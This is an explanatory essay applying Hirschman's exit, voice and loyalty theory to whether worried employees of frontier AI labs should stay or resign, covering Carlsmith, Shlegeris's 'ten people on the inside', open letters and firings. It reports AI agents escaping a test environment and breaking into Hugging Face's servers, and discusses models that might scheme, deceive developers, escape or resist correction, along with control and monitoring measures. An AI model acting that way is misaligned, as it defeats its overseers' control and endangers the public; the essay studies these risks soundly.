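# Whether safety-concerned employees of frontier AI companies should stay or leave

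## The choice, and Hirschman's theory of exit, voice and loyalty

Frontier labs are companies that develop the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They train very large neural networks on text, computer code and other data, train them further to follow instructions and complete tasks, and then sell access to them. Some employees do capabilities work, which makes the models more powerful. They run larger training runs, improve algorithms, and build models that can act for longer without a person's help. Others do safety work, which is meant to make the models controllable, honest or hard to misuse. For instance, they test models for dangerous abilities or study what goes on inside the networks. The two kinds of work overlap, since training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it easier both to control and to sell.

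Some of the people who do this work believe it could end in catastrophe, even human extinction. The heads of all three companies acknowledged the possibility in May 2023, when they signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A model's aims come from training rather than from engineers writing them line by line, and nobody can yet inspect a finished model and confirm how it will behave in circumstances the training did not cover. These employees therefore worry that a model much more capable than its makers might pursue something they never intended, and resist correction. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, would increase the danger because people would have less time to notice a mistake. Other employees worry more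 about people misusing the systems, for example to build biological weapons. Competition makes both problems worse, since a lab that stops to test gives its rivals time to catch up.

An insider, meaning a current employee who thinks the lab's work carries serious risk, has five main courses open:

- She can stay and argue. She raises objections with colleagues and managers, presses for stricter tests or slower releases, and perhaps does safety work in the meantime.
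- She can stay and refuse part of the work, such as a training run she thinks reckless, and let the company decide what to do about it.
- She can move to another lab that she trusts more.
- She can act jointly with colleagues, through an open letter, a shared demand or a threat to resign together.
- She can leave the frontier labs altogether, quietly or with a public explanation.

People combine these options, and often go through several in turn. The question drew wider attention in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning, but it is much older than the AI industry. The standard terms for discussing it come from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the German-born economist Albert O. Hirschman.

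Hirschman had made a similar choice himself, under far worse conditions. In a 1974 preface, he traced the book to his emigration from Germany after Hitler took power, when he and most of the other young people left a weakened Jewish community behind (Heins, 2020). He wrote that effective protest was no longer possible for those who left or for those who stayed, but that the book's true origin might still be "a carefully repressed sense of guilt".

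### Decline, exit and voice

Hirschman observed that any firm, organisation or state will sometimes perform worse than it could, often for accidental reasons, and that most have enough slack to continue that way for some time. He wanted to know what makes the people in charge notice the lapse and repair it.

Customers or members can respond by exit, which means that they stop buying the product or leave the organisation, or by voice. Heins quotes the definition of voice as "any attempt at all to change, rather than to escape from" a bad state of affairs, and it ranges from a private complaint to a mass protest. Economists had studied exit and mostly ignored voice, while political scientists knew about petitions and campaigns but paid little attention to people who left. Hirschman's favourite example of economists neglecting voice was Milton Friedman's case for school vouchers, in which Friedman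 described withdrawing a child from a school as the direct way for parents to express their views about it. Hirschman objected that the direct way to express a view is to state it.

Exit influences management indirectly, through a fall in sales that leads the firm to look for the fault and correct it. Hirschman thought this works only if a firm has both alert and inert customers. The alert ones leave early, which warns the firm, while the inert ones keep buying, which gives it time to recover. If every customer were alert, the firm would collapse before it could fix the problem. He also described a case in which exit achieves nothing. If every firm in an industry sells a product with the same defect, dissatisfied customers move from one firm to the next, each firm gains about as many as it loses, and no manager sees a fall in revenue. The customers would do better to stop switching and complain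 together. An insider who thinks all the frontier labs are taking unacceptable risks is looking at an industry of this type.

Voice gives management more information than exit because it includes an explanation of what is wrong, but it takes effort and may fail. Hirschman treated exit as final. A customer who has left can no longer complain as a customer, but one who complains can still leave later, so someone who hopes voice will work has a reason to postpone leaving. The political theorist Brian Barry objected in 1974 that Hirschman had merged two separate decisions, whether to leave and whether to speak. A member can leave noisily or stay and keep quiet, and both are common among employees. Some resign publicly as a form of voice, and much of what looks like loyalty from outside is employees keeping quiet.

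The possibility of exit strengthens voice, because managers have more reason to listen to someone they could lose. But it can also weaken it, because people who can leave easily will not bother to learn how to argue, organise and negotiate. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) uses a small game-theoretic model to show how both can be true.

In Gehlbach's game the members of an organisation and its leaders disagree over a policy, *x*, which can take any value from 0 to 1. If the members stay, they receive *x* and the leaders receive 1 − *x*. If the members leave, they receive *m* and the leaders receive *d* (these letters are simpler than Gehlbach's own). The sum *m* + *d* is less than 1, so a departure wastes something that the two sides could have shared. At the start the members decide whether to pay a cost, *w*, to organise themselves, and organising is what voice consists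 of in the game. If they do not organise, the leaders make a take-it-or-leave-it offer just good enough to keep them, and *x* = *m*. If they do organise, the two sides bargain and split the gain from staying together equally, which gives

*x* = (1 + *m* − *d*) / 2

It follows that organising pays whenever

*w* < (1 − *m* − *d*) / 2

Suppose, for example, that *m* is 0.4 and *d* is 0.2. Unorganised members get 0.4 and organised members get 0.6, so organising is worthwhile at any cost below 0.2. If the members' alternatives improve and *m* rises to 0.6, they get 0.6 without organising and 0.7 with it. The difference has shrunk to 0.1, so fewer groups will find organising worthwhile. A good exit option thus strengthens members who have already organised but discourages others from starting. Now suppose that *m* is 0.4 again, but the members' departure would leave the leaders with nothing, so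 *d* is 0. Organised members then get 0.7 rather than 0.4, and voice is worth a cost of up to 0.3. Members therefore have more reason to speak up together when their departure would hurt the leaders more.

Nobody in this game ever leaves, because the leaders know exactly what it takes to keep everyone and always offer it. The threat of leaving is enough to win concessions. This result depends on the strong assumptions that members are identical, both sides have full information, and members coordinate whenever it would benefit them. Real groups often fail to coordinate because each person would like the others to bear the burden. Real members also differ, and Hirschman saw a special danger in how they differ.

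### Why the most committed may leave first

Hirschman noticed this danger in Nigeria, where he studied the state railways in the 1960s. The railways were losing freight to trucks even on hauls of hundreds of miles, where trains should have had the advantage. The competition had not led the managers to improve the service, although an economist would expect it to. Hirschman gave two reasons. Losing customers did not frighten the managers, because the public treasury covered the deficit. And the shippers who suffered most from bad service, who would have made the most trouble if they had been forced to rely on trains, were the first to switch to trucks. That left the railways with customers who did not mind the bad service very much, so the managers faced less pressure to improve it.

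The case arises because a rise in price and a fall in quality can drive away different customers first. When a price rises, the first to leave are those who were barely willing to buy, so the firm loses little useful criticism. When quality falls, the customers who valued the product most may leave first, because they notice the fall and mind it. Hirschman gave the example of public schools, where the parents who care most about education, and who would fight hardest for improvements, are often the first to pay for a private school.

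Hirschman added that quality-minded people leave early only if they have something better to go to, even at a higher price. If every alternative is worse, they are the last to leave. An insider who can find a more careful lab, or a research institute that pays much less, is like the parent with a private school nearby, and her lab is likely to lose its best advocates for caution to such places. An insider who believes her own lab is the most careful of a reckless group has nowhere better to go, and by Hirschman's logic she will stay and argue. Like the railway that could run a deficit, a lab with plenty of money and many applicants for each post can lose its critics with little effect on its business.

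### Loyalty

The people with the most useful voice may also be the quickest to leave. Hirschman thought loyalty could hold them back for a while. By loyalty he meant an attachment to the organisation that makes leaving painful even when it would be sensible on other grounds, so a loyal member tries everything else first. Loyalty is most useful where exit is easy and the alternatives are close, because without it nobody would stay long enough to put things right. But loyalty needs a limit, because a member who could never leave would have no bargaining power.

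Critics complained that loyalty could explain almost any outcome. Gehlbach distinguished two meanings of the word, one of them taken from Barry, which lead to different practical conclusions. Loyalty may act as a tax on exit, lowering *m* because leaving feels like betrayal. Or it may act as a subsidy to voice, lowering *w* because members feel a duty to improve the organisation, which makes the effort of speaking up easier to bear.

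Suppose, in the example above with *d* at 0.2, that organising takes 0.15 from what members receive. Members whose exit is worth 0.6 do not organise, and receive 0.6. If loyalty reduces the value of exit to 0.4, they organise, bargain their way to 0.6, and keep 0.45. This loyalty produces more voice but leaves the members who speak worse off, because the leaders know they are reluctant to go. The other kind of loyalty leaves the value of exit at 0.6 and reduces what organising takes, say from 0.15 to 0.05. The same members would then organise, bargain their way to 0.7, and keep 0.65. An employee who says she is staying out of loyalty may mean either kind, and only the second benefits her.

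### Public goods and public evils

In the cases so far, leaving lets a person escape the problem. Someone who changes bakers, for example, no longer eats the bad bread. At the end of his chapter on loyalty, Hirschman asked what happens when leaving doesn't provide that escape. This is the case in the book closest to the situation of someone who fears a catastrophe from AI.

A public good, such as national defence or crime prevention, is one that everybody in a community consumes together. One person's use of it takes nothing from another's, and nobody can decline it except by leaving the community. Parents who move their child to a private school are no longer customers of the public schools, but as citizens they still live among people whom those schools have educated. The same holds for public evils, which are harms that an organisation does to everyone within its reach. A policy can be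 both at once, since a stock of nuclear weapons may make one citizen feel protected and terrify her neighbour.

Hirschman's argument about such organisations depends on two conditions. The member's departure must make the organisation worse, and she must still care how it behaves after she has gone. If both hold, leaving does not relieve her of the problem. She has to compare what the organisation will do if she stays with what it will do if she leaves, and she will live with the consequences either way. Each further decline in its conduct then makes leaving seem harder to justify, because there is more for her to prevent, whereas in a normal job it would be another reason to leave. Her conviction that she must stay therefore grows the longer she stays while things get worse.

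Hirschman set out this reasoning but distrusted it. He thought people mostly used it to excuse opportunism. Still, he granted that it had real force where an organisation can inflict the worst evils, and he had in mind the great powers and their nuclear weapons. In such cases he thought a certain amount of what he called spinelessness was useful among the more enlightened officials, so that some of them would still be in their posts when a crisis came. But he insisted that they must find the courage to act at the decisive moment, and he suspected that governments already had too much spinelessness.

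The argument closely fits an insider at a frontier lab. If she believes that a badly built AI system could kill people everywhere, resigning ends her salary and her own contribution but leaves her as exposed to the danger as before. She cannot escape it by emigrating, as the citizen of a badly run country might. Hirschman saw that exit means something different when the problem is a public evil. Leaving then means resigning in protest and fighting the organisation from outside, so the member is choosing where to use her voice. The insider has to judge when she would be more effective outside the lab than in it.

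Applying this argument to a lab raises two difficulties. First, an employee who accepts it can treat any bad news as a reason to stay. A skipped safety test or a broken promise would send an ordinary employee looking for another job, but she sees it as one more reason to remain, and it is hard to say what news would persuade her to leave. Second, the belief weakens her bargaining position. In Gehlbach's game, a person who expects to suffer the harm wherever she works has a low *m*, which gives her a strong motive to organise with others but lets managers keep her with few concessions. If they know she thinks it her duty to stay, they need not take her threats to leave very seriously.

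The other difficulty is the condition that her departure makes the organisation worse. This is plausible if she does effective safety work or her objections change decisions, but the opposite may be true if she does capabilities work. Her departure might then slow the lab down, and if speed is the danger, a slower lab is less dangerous. Hirschman was thinking of members whose presence improves what the organisation produces. He said little about a member whose daily work helps to produce the evil, and for her the argument for staying has to rest on her voice alone.

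### East Germany, 1989

In his 1970 book, Hirschman treated exit and voice mainly as rivals. When discontented people left, their discontent could no longer drive protest. Rulers have long understood this, and some have allowed emigration while suppressing criticism at home. Gehlbach found that leaders in his game always have a motive to suppress voice but may or may not want to block exit. Blocking exit lets them concede less to those who remain, but makes those people more likely to organise.

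Events in Germany, where Hirschman was born, later went against the theory. In the summer and autumn of 1989, large numbers of East Germans left for West Germany, many through Hungary, which had opened its border with Austria. According to the hydraulic picture, protest at home should have weakened. Instead, the demonstrations in Leipzig, Dresden and other cities grew as people left, and the departures and protests together brought down the government. Detlef Pollack, a sociologist at Leipzig who had seen the demonstrations at close range, pointed out that this contradicted the model insofar as it treated exit and voice as working against each other. Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, acknowledged the objection and worked out a more complicated relation in which exit and voice could reinforce each other. The departures publicly discredited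 the government and emboldened people who had kept quiet until then.

Some in the crowds shouted "We want out" and others "We're staying here". Activists who spoke to Hirschman in Leipzig in 1992 remembered the second slogan as defiant: we are staying although we don't like it, and you won't get rid of us. In another version, people were staying so that things would not stay as they were. Those who wanted to leave and those who wanted to reform the country did not always get along, and a Berlin newspaper reported in September 1989 that they were marching separately. But the two groups strengthened each other, whether or not they meant to.

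Pfaff (2006) later supported the revision, arguing in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* that emigration had not suppressed protest in the way that theories of collective action would predict. Gehlbach's distinction helps to reconcile this with the older account, since in his game exit discourages people from organising but strengthens them once they have organised.

The revision matters for the labs because it drops the assumption that every departure weakens those who stay and argue. A resignation might prompt colleagues to speak up. But the East German comparison may only partly apply. East Germans left in huge numbers, in view of the whole population, and the state could not recruit new citizens to replace them, whereas a lab that loses one researcher can usually advertise the job.

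### Where a lab differs from Hirschman's organisations

Hirschman wrote mostly about customers, citizens and members of associations, and several features of a frontier lab sit awkwardly with his theory.

Someone who wants to work on the most capable models can choose among only a handful of companies, all competing with one another. An employee who moves between them withdraws her support from one lab but adds her skill to a rival. A shopper who changes shops also helps a competitor, but shops do not become dangerous by improving, as AI labs might. If the employee objects to the race itself, moving to another lab may not change it.

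Some of the work requires scarce skills, which gives a few employees leverage that Hirschman's railway customers never had. In Gehlbach's terms, the lab's *d* is low for them, so their voice should be worth more. But the game treats all members alike, while in a lab a handful of researchers may be very hard to replace and most of their colleagues are not. The employees with leverage may not be the ones who are worried. A senior capabilities researcher with no fears can have a great deal of leverage, while a worried junior member of a safety team has hardly any.

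Confidentiality further complicates the choice. Exit alerts an organisation or the public only if someone can tell why people are leaving. Lab employees generally have to keep unreleased models and internal discussions secret, and these are often what worries them. A former employee can express a general fear in public but may be unable to give the evidence for it. Her knowledge also becomes outdated quickly because she no longer sees the new models. Speaking out after leaving is therefore less effective here than in Hirschman's account, in which an official who resigns over a war can denounce a policy that everyone can see.

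The largest difference between Hirschman's cases and an AI lab is who bears the harm and whether anyone in charge considers it a lapse. Hirschman's customers suffer from the decline they complain about, and his managers would usually prefer to fix it once they learn of it. An insider at a lab may be well paid, proud of her colleagues and working on a product that improves every few months, so from the company's commercial point of view nothing has declined. She objects to a risk that falls almost entirely on people outside the company, who can neither resign from it nor complain to a manager there. Her employers may know all about the risk and believe that it is worth taking, or that a less careful company would take it if they did not. If so, there is no oversight for her to correct. For voice to work, she has to persuade people who have already considered the matter, or change the consequences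 they face for continuing.

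## The case for staying

Insiders who stay hope to persuade executives who have already considered the risk, but some of their reasons for staying do not depend on persuasion. A researcher who builds a better system for catching a model's misbehaviour has reduced the danger even if nobody above her changes their mind.

People who stay at a lab, or join one despite their fears, mostly rely on five arguments. They can do safety work that requires the company's own models. They can influence decisions and colleagues. They will be present if something critical happens, and can warn others. They can supply evidence of danger that outsiders will believe. And they help keep the company's culture aware of the risk. The argument about safety work applies mainly to people who do it, so a capabilities researcher has to rely on the other four.

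Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, has publicly explained his choice in unusual detail. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future. He took the job anyway, and his reasons include several of the five arguments.

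### Safety work on the company's own models

Outside researchers can study any model a company has released, but they cannot decide how the company trains the next one or install a monitor on the copies its engineers use in the office. Carlsmith also does a job that only an insider can do. He helps write the constitution, or model spec, which sets out the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model, Claude.

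Carlsmith himself raised an objection to this choice. Most of the extinction risk may come from models that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions will not help much. It is easy to write a rule against taking over the world, but much harder to build a model that follows it. He gave this objection some weight but had several answers. A model that obeys a badly written document could still cause a catastrophe by doing exactly what it says. The wording may matter in the large grey area between obedience and defiance. It may also affect how well training for obedience works, and it bears on other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. He also thought his background suited him to the work.

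He also expected to learn a great deal. He had written about AI development from a distance for years, and wanted to see what his proposals would look like in practice and work with the people most likely to carry them out. This is a reason to join for a while rather than to stay indefinitely. He acknowledged that he might do more valuable work elsewhere.

### Ten people at a careless company

Carlsmith chose a lab that he trusted more than its competitors. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI models, made the case for staying at a much worse one. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he imagined ten worried employees at a company that is rushing, pays lip service to AI risk, and does not take seriously the possibility that its models might scheme against it. In his view, a cautious developer would want less than a 1% chance of its AIs escaping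 in their first year of deployment, but this company makes little effort to meet any such standard. He thought it quite plausible that the industry's leader would be this careless, and very likely that at least one company would be if several were tied for the lead.

Shlegeris suggested three possible tasks for the ten employees. They could gather concrete evidence of risk, which might make the company more willing to act. They could add safety measures that make it less likely that a model escapes or causes some other disaster. Or they could do alignment research to try to produce a model that people could more safely trust to take over later work.

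The ten employees would have little political capital. Shlegeris assumed that the company, like many start-ups, lets employees begin projects without much permission, and that the ten keep their jobs as long as leaving them alone is easier than firing them. Their safety measures would therefore have to use few resources, and he sometimes imagined the group having 3% of the company's computing power. The measures also could not slow down colleagues, who would otherwise remove them. The team could use complicated techniques only if it handled the complications itself. He hoped that worried people outside the company, who would greatly outnumber the ten, would develop methods for them to use. On these assumptions, he thought ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially.

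Commenters on *Ten people on the inside* disagreed about how much computing power the ten would get. At a company with a thousand researchers, they would be 1% of the research staff, but the commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to use a higher figure argued that they could get more than a 1% share by proposing obviously reasonable projects. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind suggested 0.3%, since safety teams use less computing power than capabilities teams and the company would find their work less useful. OpenAI's record supports the lower estimates. It had promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, complained when he resigned that it had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* (2024).

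Shah believed that a 0.3% budget was enough for useful safety work. His main objection was that almost every useful measure disrupts other people's work. Even getting information from another team means interrupting somebody. He made a partial exception for asynchronous monitoring, which delays nobody because a team reviews records of what the company's models have already done. He also doubted that ten safety researchers chosen at random would achieve much, and a defender of the scenario agreed that some of them would need political skills that are uncommon in the field. Another commenter feared that managers might come to see worried employees as troublemakers and stop hiring them, or might use AI to do the important work with only a small trusted group.

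Nobody has tested Shlegeris's estimate, and the disagreement is mostly about how large companies work. His argument is most convincing where a safety measure would take few resources and hardly anyone is available to put it in place. When a commenter asked whether fewer safety staff should quit, Shlegeris replied that he usually advised people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, depending on their skills. He made an exception for Anthropic, where many others would put reasonable measures in place anyway, although he thought a person might still do research there that other companies could use.

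### Influence on decisions and colleagues

The ten employees survive by causing little trouble, which leaves them little room to oppose management. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wants lab employees to cause more trouble. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* (November 2026), he argued that their objections can work because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and because executives fear that employees who decide they are working for the bad guys will leave and be hard to replace. The second reason is Hirschman's point that the possibility of exit strengthens voice.

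Wiblin wanted Anthropic's employees to oppose a draft federal law that the company had been promoting privately. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could have asked a court to stop a dangerous training run, and any order would have expired after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Critics attacked the draft after it leaked, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that restricted state laws. Wiblin thought the promised changes still left states without the most important power, the power to halt training or deployment. He also complained that the private lobbying had made it very hard for insiders to object. Employees cannot influence a decision they do not know about, and in this case much of the pressure came from outside the company.

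Wiblin called the record of pressure on AI companies remarkable given the modest effort involved. But he was counting the work of journalists, outside experts and people who resigned, as well as objections from current employees, so it is unclear from his verdict how much those who stayed achieved.

A dispute at OpenAI shows more directly what insiders can do and what may happen to them as a result. In July 2026, some of the company's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for an investigation by METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI later fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (Indian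 Express, 2026) quoted Korbak as writing that managers had blamed the way he communicated with METR, without giving details, although talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

OpenAI denied this. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, it accused the three of violating its policies on sensitive information and said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders cannot tell which account is correct. On either account, Korbak had been able to raise concerns for months and help investigators establish the scale of the break-in, which he could hardly have done from outside. But the dispute casts doubt on Shlegeris's assumption that a company will find it easier to leave such people alone, at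 least once their work involves outsiders. Wang urged the remaining employees to take a stand, warning that the company might otherwise remove others.

### Evidence that outsiders believe

Employees of a frontier lab know the newest models and have an interest in the company's success, so their warnings are hard to dismiss as ignorance or hostility. According to Carlsmith, this credibility makes a lab well placed to study and demonstrate alarming behaviour in its models, explain the technical situation to officials, and support suitable regulation. This work depends on having employees who want to do it.

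In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace the automation of AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduced the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. He took the number of signatures as strong evidence that many insiders were frightened of what might happen next. The signatories had warned the public without resigning, and there were too many of them to dismiss easily as a few disgruntled individuals.

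The signatories, however, asked only for preparations to slow down if necessary, not for an immediate slowdown, and they did not spell out the threat of extinction. This allowed people with different views to sign, but it also makes the letter weak evidence of what employees would say against their employers' wishes. A few employees have gone further on their own. AP reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that two serving Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning after he resigned. One of them was Evan Hubinger, a leader of the company's alignment research.

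Many current employees may feel less free to speak than former ones. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews in which current and former lab employees gave their personal views on extinction risk. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (2026), Mowshowitz observed that such interviews tend to be with former employees. In his view, cultural pressure discourages current employees from taking part, and they sometimes also lack permission, especially at Anthropic. If he is right, the people with the most recent knowledge of the models are often the least able to discuss it.

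### Being present at a critical moment

Hirschman wanted some of the more enlightened officials to be in their posts when a crisis came. At a frontier lab, the crisis might be the start of recursive self-improvement, or a test suggesting that a model is deceiving its developers. Somebody will have to decide whether to continue, and a former employee will have no part in the discussion. Carlsmith's list of useful things a lab can do includes raising the alarm at the right time and in the right way, and directing large amounts of automated research towards alignment when that becomes possible.

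Secrecy strengthens the case for staying, because companies may use their most powerful models internally before releasing them, and outsiders might not learn of a dangerous development until it was too late. A worried employee could warn them. Even if she failed to stop anything, she could leave a written record of internal objections for later investigators. Some lab employees say privately that they plan to speak out if they see an imminent danger.

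Critics of this plan doubt that such an employee would have the necessary access. Companies know that employees may leak, so they will probably limit the most sensitive information to senior staff and tighten the restrictions as the stakes rise. A new recruit is unlikely to see more than worried senior staff already do. This is a good argument against joining a lab to keep watch, but a weaker argument against staying for a senior researcher who already has access. It would apply to her too if AI let the company confine its most important work to a handful of people.

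An insider may also be able to give only one warning. The law might protect her from dismissal afterwards, but managers could still move her away from sensitive work. If she knows this, she will save her warning for the best occasion, and may wait too long. This limit applies mainly to warning people outside the company, since employees can raise concerns internally many times, as Korbak did. If several insiders were willing to speak, the public would depend less on one person's timing, though each might leave the warning to the others.

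Her evidence would also have to be clear to people who do not work on AI. The danger may well grow gradually, with no single event that everyone recognises as the point to stop. Evidence that seems damning to a researcher could look ambiguous to a legislator, so she may wait for something more conclusive. Two events in 2026 suggest that the public doesn't always need secret technical proof. The Hugging Face break-in required little interpretation, and Coxon's general warning, which he posted online, reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to AP. But neither event makes a strong case for waiting inside. The break-in became public after the damage, through ordinary disclosures and METR's investigation, and Coxon attracted attention by leaving.

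An employee who stays for the critical moment also needs to be on a project where she could affect it. According to the summary in 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026), Wiblin advised lab staff in October 2026 to ask whether their current project was their best opportunity to delay recursive self-improvement or keep it from going disastrously wrong, and to move immediately if it was not. In November, 80,000 Hours described Anthropic's AI as already helping to build its successor, so an insider who is still waiting should be able to explain what she is waiting for.

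### Keeping the company's culture aware of risk

Even an employee with no special access may affect how her colleagues think. Capabilities researchers are more likely to take the danger seriously if they eat lunch with someone who worries about it than if they only talk to one another. Alberto Romero, in *the singularity paradox* (September 2026), divided lab employees into those who would rather not be building superhuman AI but believe they are needed to make it safe, and those who are delighted to be building it. He argued that as the worried group leaves, the enthusiasts are free to go faster. Similarly, Hirschman's railways faced less pressure to improve after their most demanding customers left.

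The essay is partly a joke, and Romero ends by imagining both groups quitting and returning in an endless cycle. OpenAI's experience is more informative. By May 2024, Transformer had counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left the company, two of them reportedly fired. Leike said at the time that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This fits the prediction that a company becomes less careful as its worried employees leave, but Leike was describing a change that happened while he and many of the others were still there. Their presence did not prevent it, and may only have slowed it.

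Coxon's account of working at both OpenAI and Anthropic raises a further problem for the argument. In Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), he said that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but raced anyway because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. He was explaining why he had left, and his former colleagues might put it differently. Still, if he is even partly right, a company can be fully aware of the danger and keep racing.

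### Working for a company that might cause the catastrophe

The belief that nobody else will act responsibly is an argument for Anthropic's existence rather than for any particular job there. If the argument is sound, it justifies the work of people who make Claude more powerful as well as those who make it safer. Carlsmith first asked whether the company does more good than harm, and then separately whether his own work would.

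In his view, the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is that somebody else might build it anyway. He thinks no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for doing it safely, and that benefits such as better medicine do not currently justify the risk. He would prefer enforceable international limits until people understand the technology much better. But he did not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own, since some of its competitors would probably continue.

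He thought Anthropic did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. The company adds to the race and may bring dangerous systems closer, but he gave more weight to the good a lab can do through research, evidence and support for regulation. It seemed to him that the industry would be worse without Anthropic, though he added that a fair comparison would have to consider what its employees would be doing instead. He was also wary of relying on the company to do the right thing when it would cost a great deal commercially. This reservation matters because halting development at a dangerous moment could be the most valuable thing a lab ever does, and would also be one of the most expensive.

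Carlsmith did not treat the company's overall effect as decisive. He accepted that an employee should normally expect to strengthen whatever her employer is doing, so someone who works for a harmful company will probably do harm. But he thought a particular person's work could have the opposite effect. He knew people doing safety work at organisations he considered worse than Anthropic, and it seemed to him that they were both doing good and acting rightly. He acknowledged that the ethics can get complicated and relied on this intuition without offering a full theory, so someone who does not share it will need a further argument.

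Carlsmith also answered several objections to safety-minded people joining labs. One is that they should concentrate on slowing or stopping AI development, and can do this better from outside because companies will resist restraint. Carlsmith agreed that restraint was extremely important, but pointed out that most proposals for a pause are meant to buy time for safety research, which somebody has to do. He also thought people inside a lab could promote restraint, for example by sharing evidence of danger.

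Another objection is that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry most about AI. They may come to think alike or become reluctant to criticise the company, and other organisations lose their help. Carlsmith accepted that this was a real drawback and that he was adding to it by joining. He joined anyway because he thought working on Claude's constitution at Anthropic was a better opportunity for him than anything comparable elsewhere. Shlegeris's reasoning makes the objection harder to answer for people with less specialised skills, since an additional person adds least where many are already available.

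Carlsmith also worried that the job would restrict what he could say. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval to write specifically about his work there. He could publish freely on other subjects, including AI, if he made clear that he was not speaking for the company, and he would keep its communications staff informally updated. He admitted that social pressure could still inhibit him, and that new colleagues and company shares could distort his judgement. He said he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write what he wanted. The terms he agreed are useful, but he was already an established writer when he negotiated them, and a junior researcher may not get the same.

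Finally, outsiders might take his decision as an endorsement of everything Anthropic does. Carlsmith replied that it was a partial endorsement, because he felt better about Anthropic's attitude to safety than some competitors'. But he believed he was substantially more worried about losing control of AI than most of the company's leaders and staff, and thought he might push harder for regulation than they did. He published his reasons partly to show how far his support went. Most people who hear that a prominent critic has joined Anthropic will never read them, though, and he granted that some misunderstanding was perhaps inevitable.

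## The case for leaving

Carlsmith thought a person could do good at a company whose overall effect was harmful. People who argue for leaving dispute this on several grounds, which they often don't separate. Some think the work itself does harm. Some think that even safety work helps a lab build more dangerous models, or gives it an excuse to. Others think a worried employee could do more good elsewhere, or that the company has behaved so badly that nobody should keep working for it. An employee can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. For example, a safety researcher might consider her own project valuable and still resign because her employer has broken a promise.

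### Adding to the danger

Critics of lab work argue that no frontier lab is on course to learn how to control a model much more capable than people before somebody builds one, so anyone who speeds up development makes a catastrophe more likely. The undated forum post *Do you work at an AI lab?* bluntly urges employees to resign the same day for this reason.

Robert O'Callahan, who worked on chip-design tools at Google, gave a milder version of the argument when he left in September 2026. According to Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'*, his team was trying to make AI much cheaper and quicker to respond, which he did not think was good for people when the technology was already "progressing too fast". He wasn't certain it would end in disaster, but the real risk alarmed him. He said it was practically impossible to move to a Google project that did not accelerate AI.

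His argument relies on the premises that faster progress is more dangerous and that his own work speeds it up. Defenders of lab work question both.

Remmelt Ellen, who wrote *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, complained that 80,000 Hours advertised lab jobs, including some with no connection to safety. The organisation replied that such a job could be the best next step for some of its readers. In its article on the subject, it guessed that slower progress would be better, all else being equal, but suggested that fast progress by careful labs might keep less careful ones out of the field. It also suggested that a later transition to very powerful AI might be more abrupt, because the supply of computing power would have kept growing in the meantime. Ellen answered that each leading lab could use the argument about careful labs against the others, and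 that computing power does not grow by itself, since the labs' own purchases lead chip makers to expand production. His replies weaken the general case for speed, though some kinds of capabilities work could still do more good than harm.

One objection to the other premise is the replacement effect, the part of an employee's contribution that a successor would have made anyway. One person who replied to the forum post put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 50%, but still thought worried employees should stay, because their successors would be almost as good at the research and care much less about the danger. A commenter on Ellen's essay went further and thought it was probably good for worried people to take capabilities jobs, because they might see more of what a company was developing than its safety staff do, and managers would find their fears harder to dismiss.

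This defence works best for an engineer of ordinary skill who is unusually persuasive. If an engineer's skills are scarce, a successor would be slower, so she speeds the lab up by staying. Her scarce skills also give her more influence over management, and the argument for staying depends on her using it.

### Whether safety work helps the labs to scale

Critics of lab work extend this argument to most of what the labs' safety teams do. They believe this work enables or excuses the continued training of ever more capable models but doesn't address the hard problems. The hardest is getting a system smarter than its overseers to do what they intend when they can no longer check its work.

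People who argue for leaving point out that safety techniques have commercial uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the lab trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. This made models easier to direct and chatbots good enough to sell. Plans to supervise advanced AI with other AI may require systems as good as human researchers, which a lab might build before anyone knows how to align them. Even a test for a dangerous ability can give engineers a target to improve on. The company does not need a researcher's agreement to use her work in these ways, because it controls what she produces, and it may forbid her to take that work elsewhere.

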